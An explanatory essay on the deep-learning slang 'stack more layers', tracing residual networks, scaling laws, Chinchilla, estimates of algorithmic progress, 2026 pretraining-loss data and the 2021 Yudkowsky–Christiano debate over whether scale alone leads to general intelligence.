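# "Stack more layers": the slang phrase and the argument over scaling in deep learning

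## Where does "stack more layers" come from, and what does it mean?

"Stack more layers" is machine learning slang for improving an AI system by making its neural network bigger and training it for longer, without any new understanding of how the network works. People mostly use it as a joke. Critics use it to mock the field for giving up on theory and relying on hardware for its results. Others use it to admit that the crude approach keeps working and the theorists look silly. The phrase also has a literal meaning, because a neural network is a stack of layers, and in the mid-2010s researchers wanted to know whether adding more layers made a network better. Later writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the phrase in arguments over how much AI could improve through scale alone.

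### Layers, parameters and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "husky", by passing a list of numbers through a series of steps called layers. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of values a layer handles at once is its width. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The explainer *Deep Learning* points out that without the nonlinear function, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

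A network's adjustable weights are called its parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The measure of error is called the loss, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) puts the training compute for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Scaling means increasing parameters, training data or compute while keeping the method largely the same.

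GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list by drawing in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, then running the result through a small network and adding the output to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

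### The literal question

Much of the early evidence about depth came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2014 the top two entries in classification were both much deeper than the 2012 winner. Google's GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, came first. The runner-up, VGGNet, showed that deeper networks generally do better, which "was not obvious at that time", according to *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018).

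*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, called greater size the most straightforward way to improve a network but gave two reasons against relying on it. More parameters make a network more likely to overfit, or memorize its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. And widening two consecutive layers together raises the amount of computation quadratically. GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side within each module and compressed the data before the steps that needed the most computation. It used a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 winner and was significantly more accurate. Szegedy and colleagues credited most of the field's recent progress to new ideas and better architectures. They had an interest in that view, having just designed an architecture, but GoogLeNet's parameter count supports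 it.

A year later, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft asked, "Is learning better networks as easy as stacking more layers?" The answer was no for plain networks, which just stack one layer on another. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network had higher error than a 20-layer one, and the error of a 110-layer plain network stayed above 60%. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, the first guess of an 18-layer plain network was wrong on 27.94% of the validation images, compared with 28.54% for a 34-layer one.

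The gap on ImageNet is small, but it should not exist, because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. Training failed to find a solution that good. Overfitting cannot explain the failure, because the deeper networks did worse even on the images they had trained on. Kaiming He and colleagues named this the degradation problem.

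They also checked whether the correction signal that travels back from the output during training was the problem, since in deep networks it can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers. Their networks already included a standard remedy, and the signals were a healthy size. Tripling the number of training steps did not help either. He and colleagues guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later work.

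Their fix was the shortcut connection. Suppose that H(x) is the function that a small block of layers ought to compute from its input x. A plain block has to learn H(x) directly. A residual block learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the network then adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If an extra residual block should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights toward zero. A plain block would have to learn to reproduce its input through several nonlinear steps, which is apparently hard. If the ideal is a small adjustment to the input, the residual block also starts close to the solution. Adding the input to the block's output requires no new parameters and hardly any computation, so the comparison between plain and residual networks is fair.

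With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet fell to 25.03%. The 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%, so shortcuts helped where added depth had been hurting accuracy. Networks with these shortcuts, called ResNets, could be made much deeper. A 152-layer version left the right label out of its top five guesses 4.49% of the time, and a combination of six networks lowered that to 3.57% and won the 2015 contest. Greater depth did not mean greater scale here, since the 152-layer network was about eight times as deep as VGGNet but needed less computation per image.

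The residual networks on CIFAR-10 show where the gains ran out:

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51% |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93% |

The 1,202-layer network trained without trouble and got its training error below 0.1%, yet it did worse on new images than the 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues blamed overfitting, arguing that 19.4 million parameters were too many for such a small dataset. They did not test whether stronger safeguards against overfitting would have helped. Stacking layers therefore worked once researchers had found the right kind of layer, but the amount of data still limited how many layers were useful.

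### The joke

Researchers were already joking about depth in 2014. The first reference in that year's paper by Szegedy and colleagues is an internet meme, "we need to go deeper", and the Google team named its architecture Inception partly after it. Know Your Meme's *We Need To Go Deeper* traces the line to the film *Inception*, released in July 2010, and to a Reddit post later that month. In February 2016 the data-science site KDnuggets published a drawing, *Cartoon*, in which a "Professor Heff Ginton", plainly the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, tries even deeper deep learning. Neither joke uses the words "stack more layers".

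One image contrasts a scholarly speech about statistical learning theory with a clown who shouts "STACK MORE LAYERS". A few searches turned up no copy of it, so it is unclear where or when it was first posted.

The joke's target is statistical learning theory, which tries to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Its traditional advice is to keep the model simple relative to the amount of data, and the clown does the opposite. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues ended the optimism about extending such proofs to deep networks, though it concedes that the field was not doing well before then. Zhang and colleagues had shown that ordinary image networks could fit randomly assigned labels, so the networks' success on real photographs could not come from being too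 simple to memorize. Because the clown has no known date, it is unclear whether the joke came before or after that paper.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen captions a picture about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, "just stack moar layers lol!" AlphaGo Zero did have many layers. Notes hosted by Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, describe a "residual tower" of one convolutional block followed by 19 or 39 residual blocks, which use the shortcut connection from ResNet. For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained networks of the older type and the residual type on the same games. The residual design added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A 600-point lead means winning roughly 97% of games.

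But the layers were only one part of the program. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, 29 million games in its longest run. Before each move it searched ahead through possible continuations, and the network was then trained to match the moves the search selected. The finished program had a rating of 5,185. Without the search, the same network was rated 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the European champion. The stack of layers could therefore play at a professional level on its own, though it had learned to do so from the search. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 points. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the gain in power and efficiency to the change of algorithm. The larger network also trained for 40 days instead of three, so its results don't isolate the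 effect of doubling the blocks.

### From depth to scale

In Branwen's caption, "layers" stands for scale in general rather than depth. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues in the surrounding passage that neural networks get better as the network, the data, the compute, and even the difficulty of the problem grow. In later arguments, people used the phrase in this broader sense, as shorthand for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple networks become generally intelligent given enough scale and varied data.

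Language models show how far the phrase had moved from its literal meaning. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2, but only twice as many layers (96, up from 48 in the largest GPT-2). A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so most of the increase came from making the layers between seven and eight times as wide. Adding layers was also still difficult, because it raises the chance that training gets stuck. As with ResNet, greater depth required a change of method. *Pile on the Layers!* describes DeepNorm, a method developed after GPT-3 that let transformers train with about ten times as many layers as before.

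What do the extra layers do in a language model? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to isolate their contribution. They took about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained for a 2022 study of scaling, and fitted a formula that gives width and depth separate terms:

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

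Here L is the loss, m the width, ℓ the depth and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The fit gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so the depth term is roughly inversely proportional to depth. If β is exactly 1, going from 48 layers to 96 halves that term, and adding another 48 removes only a further sixth of its value at 48 layers. Adding layers doesn't change the other terms. The formula matched the data to within 0.4% on average, but the uncertainty in β is large and the data come from a single model family.

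Liu and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models, by treating a token's list of numbers as an arrow in space and measuring how far each layer turns it. The first and last layers made large turns. The middle layers made small, similar turns for 99.6% of tokens in the model they studied most closely, and in deeper models each middle layer turned the arrow less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In the textbook picture, early layers pick up simple features and later layers build abstractions out of them. If language models worked that way, a deeper model would instead keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new stages on top.

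That left two explanations. The middle layers might take small steps along one smooth path, or they might make many rough attempts at the same correction, with errors that partly cancel. Neighboring updates in Pythia had little correlation, which counts against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues then trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the larger network's layers were unrelated, β came out at 1. When they were identical, which makes the path smooth, β started near 1 but could rise to 3 with enough training. They concluded that language models mostly average. This is consistent with β = 1, because averaging ℓ independent errors of equal size leaves a squared error 1/ℓ as large.

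Liu and colleagues suspect that the residual design is partly responsible, since a shortcut makes it easy for each layer to add a small correction. He and colleagues had similarly found in 2015 that individual layers changed the signal less in their deeper ResNets. Liu and colleagues call this way of using depth inefficient but robust, and suggest that getting more out of each layer may take a new architecture.

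## Did AI's gains come from scale or from new ideas?

The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge of the problem is the obvious way to improve a program when the hardware is fixed, but far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

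Sutton gave four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. In Go, about 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat those built on human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical models won a 1970s competition against systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple tube-like shapes, but later deep networks had little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

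Deep Blue also relied on human chess knowledge. Its chips scored positions by checking for roughly 8,000 patterns that its engineers had designed, and a grandmaster helped tune the program. Still, chess programs kept moving in the direction Sutton described. In 2023 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, deleted its hand-written evaluation and left a neural network to score positions.

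The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity was as important as before but had moved to designing network architectures and to collecting and labeling training data. Convolution, for example, builds in the human knowledge that a cat on the left of a photograph is still a cat on the right, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Brooks also complained that deep networks need far more examples than a person does, and that hardware was no longer improving as it used to. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work and the electricity.

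Later work weakened Brooks's convolution example. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced convolution with a nearly standard transformer that cuts a photograph into patches. The transformer did worse than ResNets when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. With enough data, the network could learn what convolution had supplied. Brooks's larger point still holds, because people still had to invent the transformer and gather the 300 million images.

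Sutton would probably agree with that much. In "The Bitter Lesson," he recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows, and his two examples are search and learning. He does not recommend enlarging whatever network is at hand, which is what "stack more layers" suggests. Before ResNet, for example, a plain 56-layer network was a bigger version of a method that did not scale.

### The scaling hypothesis

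Sutton was writing about which research strategies win. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a bolder claim about intelligence itself, and distinguishes two versions. The weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, is that general intelligence will need large amounts of compute, but researchers must still invent the right components, roughly comparable to the different parts of the brain, one by one. The strong version, which he attributed to OpenAI, is that most of the inventing is done once researchers have an architecture that scales. They can then train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

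Branwen argued that predicting text would lead to intelligence. In his account, a model learns the easy regularities first: which letters and words are common, then grammar, then which topics go together. The remaining errors are in places where a good prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as the last line of a logical argument. Those errors add little to the average loss, so a small improvement late in training can reflect a large gain in ability.

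GPT-3 was his main evidence. It had almost the same design as GPT-2, so scale was the main difference, and its loss kept falling along the expected curve with no sign of leveling off. It could also do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a 13-billion-parameter version did so only about half the time. This is good evidence that scale produces abilities nobody programmed in, but much weaker evidence that the same curve leads to general intelligence, since it comes from one family of models on mostly short tasks.

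Even the strong version of the scaling hypothesis requires some invention at the start, because someone has to find an architecture that scales. It also requires varied data. The phrase "stack more layers" leaves out both requirements.

### Scaling laws

Both arguments are vague without a measure of how much scale improves a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

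Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of layers hardly mattered when the total number of parameters was held about equal. A wide six-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's shape. They also advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. By their formula, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data.

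That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They blamed the earlier result on a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) later traced the disagreement to other details, including how to count the computation in the last layer. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted was:

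L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can remove. The second and third terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to compute the correction. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters reduces loss as much as a 1% increase in data.

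The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly and had implausibly small error margins. Its refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to GPT-3, to an imaginary GPT-3 with ten times the parameters, and to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its result.

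| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| GPT-3, ten times the parameters | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |

With the published constants, GPT-3's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25. The model's size accounts for only 0.06 of that, so multiplying the parameters by ten can't help much. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's. The refitted constants are more favorable to large models and put that limit at 1.95, slightly better than the loss they predict for Chinchilla. With either set of constants, Chinchilla at least matches a GPT-3 with ten times the parameters, using less than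 a fifth of the compute.

These losses are approximate. Rounding the refit's exponents to two decimals lowers the losses by about 0.01, so the refit's last two rows are effectively tied. The constants also come from DeepMind's data and from models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the GPT-3 rows are extrapolations. But DeepMind tested the main conclusion directly by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

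Chinchilla's gains are hard to credit to scale alone or to new ideas alone. Its architecture was almost the same as Gopher's, and it did better because it was trained on more text. But the largest language models of the time had used their compute badly, and it took experiments to find a better split between model size and training data.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers often measure new ideas by how much compute they save. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It used a formula like Chinchilla's but treated better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and data, with their effect growing by a constant percentage each year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. It still attributed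 60–95% of recent performance gains to greater compute and data, because training runs had grown faster than methods had improved.

Other estimates of the pace are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month figure with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year (a halving time of six months) and a price-based estimate of about threefold a year (seven and a half months).

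All these figures assume that an idea saves a fixed share of compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Published results on other innovations added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

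Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before 2017. As compute grew, the transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage widened. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could explain a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The same switch produced a far smaller gain at small scale.

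Recurrent networks would have scaled badly for two reasons. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before it, which wastes hardware built to do many calculations at once. It also has to compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues saw the effect of this limit in 2020, when LSTMs in their experiments predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept benefiting from earlier text. Without the transformer, much of the money spent on larger training runs would have bought less. Attention isn't the only possible route, but Mamba, one alternative, was also a new idea. Gu and Dao (2023) designed it as a recurrent model that trains efficiently in parallel, and reported that a version with about 3 billion parameters matched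 transformers twice its size.

One critic, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objected that the small-model experiments covered only six techniques and left out many used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. For example, these models split each layer into hundreds of small "experts" and run only a few for each token. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of current progress, but it weakens the historical claim less, since both models came out after 2023.

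If the value of an idea depends on scale, measured progress depends on the scale at which a company compares its old and new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new methods look about three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, their gain might be only 2.5-fold. The difference between the two measurements is small because compute has only tripled. Over a decade in which compute grows by many thousands of times, it can be enormous.

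Better data may also explain some of the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below the usual estimates and fits the finding that progress at small scale has been slow.

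Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. They argue that much of it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable or fitting the calculation into memory, and that tests on small models cannot show this benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text. So the 12-to-3.7 split probably doesn't hold for frontier models. "Data" also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument, because the 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens and later ones were both far larger and better filtered.

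### The 2026 loss data

Most of these studies rely on old or small models, because the leading companies rarely publish how their newest models perform in training. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. His view is close to the strong scaling hypothesis.

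The measure is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the probability given to a typical correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

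METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined when pretraining loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

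Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under the Chinchilla formula, with parameters and data in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a third of the remaining removable loss, so each successive increase removes less. If compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same, the yearly drop in loss shrinks. For that drop to grow several times larger, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, improved its methods or data, or done both.

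One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its existing computing capacity for a few larger runs. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

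Anthropic's data fit that account fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If a breakthrough available to everyone had caused the faster decline, the two curves should bend more similarly. However, the companies used different test data, so the comparison is loose.

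The break could also be partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 could look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The test set also consists entirely of code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at much else.

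Pretraining loss does not capture a large part of recent progress. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's gains in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also warns that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

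In 2026 the mismatch is reversed, with a break in the loss but none at the same point in two broad indexes of capability, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in December that this happens because models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mostly this way, and its recent ones more through pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

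Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. OpenAI's graph doesn't show how much compute each model used, so readers can't tell whether a drop came from a larger training run or a better method.

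## What was predicted about "stack more layers", and who was right?

In the autumn of 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3, people began making predictions about "stack more layers". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published chat transcripts in which he argued with other researchers about the future of AI. His main opponent on scale was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly as companies spent more on it. Yudkowsky expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can, would need something GPT-3 lacked.

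### What Yudkowsky thought was missing

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 counted against his view. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei had predicted something like it, but it wasn't enough to convince him that a much larger GPT would match a human. He said he had ideas for reaching AGI in a way that "isn't just scaling up Stack More Layers", but he wouldn't describe them, because correct ideas would be dangerous to publish and wrong ones would make a bad argument.

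The larger GPT he had in mind came from an estimate published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which started from the size of the human brain. The model would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and train for 10¹³ steps of 10¹⁶ operations each. The total, 10²⁹ operations, is roughly 300,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Yudkowsky thought the brain was the wrong basis for the estimate. He argued, in effect, that nobody would estimate a computer's electricity use from the calories a person eats, and he saw no reason for computation to be different.

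Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had the same dispute in September 2021. Christiano thought that size was the main difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, so a bigger brain must help only once evolution has found good enough algorithms. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, and Christiano said that big brains mostly operate big bodies. Cotra asked for a calculation of how fast brains should have grown if size were enough, but Yudkowsky didn't have one. The analogy doesn't settle much, though language models fit Yudkowsky's view in one respect, since extra compute improved them more after the switch to transformers.

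Nobody in the discussion thought GPT-3 was enough as it stood. Yudkowsky doubted that even a quadrillion dollars could scale it up to "foom", his word for runaway self-improvement. Cotra agreed, and said a system built on that budget would probably have a different architecture. They disagreed about how much had to change and whether progress would come in steps or in a jump.

Yudkowsky made two other claims to Ngo that we can now check. Ngo had remarked that it was hard to make a neural network use more compute while answering a question. One of Yudkowsky's claims was that designs with this kind of limitation would probably be replaced by better ones before anyone scaled them to general intelligence. He was partly right. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, removed much of the limitation, but most of them are still transformers.

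Yudkowsky's other claim was about science. Ngo asked him to imagine a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether it would make new points or repeat ones from the internet. He thought a model could repeat points without being able to do science at all. By that standard, a model would have to produce new results, however fluently it talked.

### The guess about GPT-4

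Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated in 2021 that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. A commenter on one of the transcripts, apparently Yudkowsky, guessed that stacking more layers had "basically stopped scaling in real output quality" at GPT-3's level. He reasoned that OpenAI could easily afford a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so if it wasn't building one, it probably didn't expect a big gain.

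Another commenter replied that Altman had also said GPT-4 would use a lot more compute. In that case, scaling might still be working, and OpenAI might have found a better use for the compute than a larger model. The Chinchilla result soon showed that training on more data was such a use. The guess may also have been wrong to assume that OpenAI had decided against a larger model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters, almost exactly the size OpenAI was assumed to have rejected.

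Models kept improving with scale. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Yudkowsky conceded the point in March 2023 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. He had expected that researchers would stack up transformers and then need one more discovery to reach something that was clearly a general intelligence. He guessed that OpenAI had instead put about 20 times as much compute into roughly the same architecture, and he thought the result was on the threshold of general intelligence.

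He also said he was trying not to be wrong in the same way again. Someone whose forecasts keep missing in the same direction should adjust the next one by more than the latest miss alone would suggest. So he conceded that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence.

Yudkowsky did not predict a ceiling on everything. In the same 2021 comments, he guessed that a network of GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if researchers found the right way to train it. He wrote that the architecture might look as if somebody had just "Stacked More Layers". He gave no date, and Christiano didn't find the guess surprising, so it hardly distinguishes their views. But it was a good guess, since language models smaller than GPT-3 now translate fluently between the two languages.

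### Christiano's five-year forecast

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to commit to more predictions like that one. Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a jump that should have surprised believers in smooth progress, and Christiano worked through the numbers. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which at that rate was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano put it about ten years ahead of the trend, up from his initial estimate of five. This was a large concession, but he argued that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, while language models were already becoming an industry, where big surprises are rarer.

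In the comments on the transcript, Yudkowsky asked him what "Stack More Layers" might produce in the next five years. He answered in late 2021, and his answer can now be checked.

Christiano's recipe was to stack more layers, use known training strategies, and add simple strategies for test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. He allowed "nothing clever" in the training, and the test-time strategies could use the network only as a black box. He expected continuous improvement in reasoning (for example, theorem-proving), learning new motor skills, and automated research, including proposing and running machine-learning experiments. He expected "crappy versions of all of them" in five years, not human-level performance.

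He also thought it "pretty likely" that the same recipe could produce a system clearly "on track" to improve itself and eventually foom. Such a system would propose changes to itself and judge them well enough to move in the right direction, though very slowly. He compared it to a dumb kid with bad judgment who was far more focused and conscientious than any real child. He put the odds at "10% unconditionally, but much higher given a serious effort". These statements are consistent if "pretty likely" described what was possible and the 10% was the chance that somebody would build it.

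### Theorem-proving

Christiano was right that theorem-proving would improve, but much too cautious about how much. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

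djbinder found no support for discounting such results because AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can come from searching many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Nobody would call solving an open problem a crappy version of theorem-proving. It also meets the standard Yudkowsky set for Ngo, at least in mathematics, because a model cannot copy the solution from the internet.

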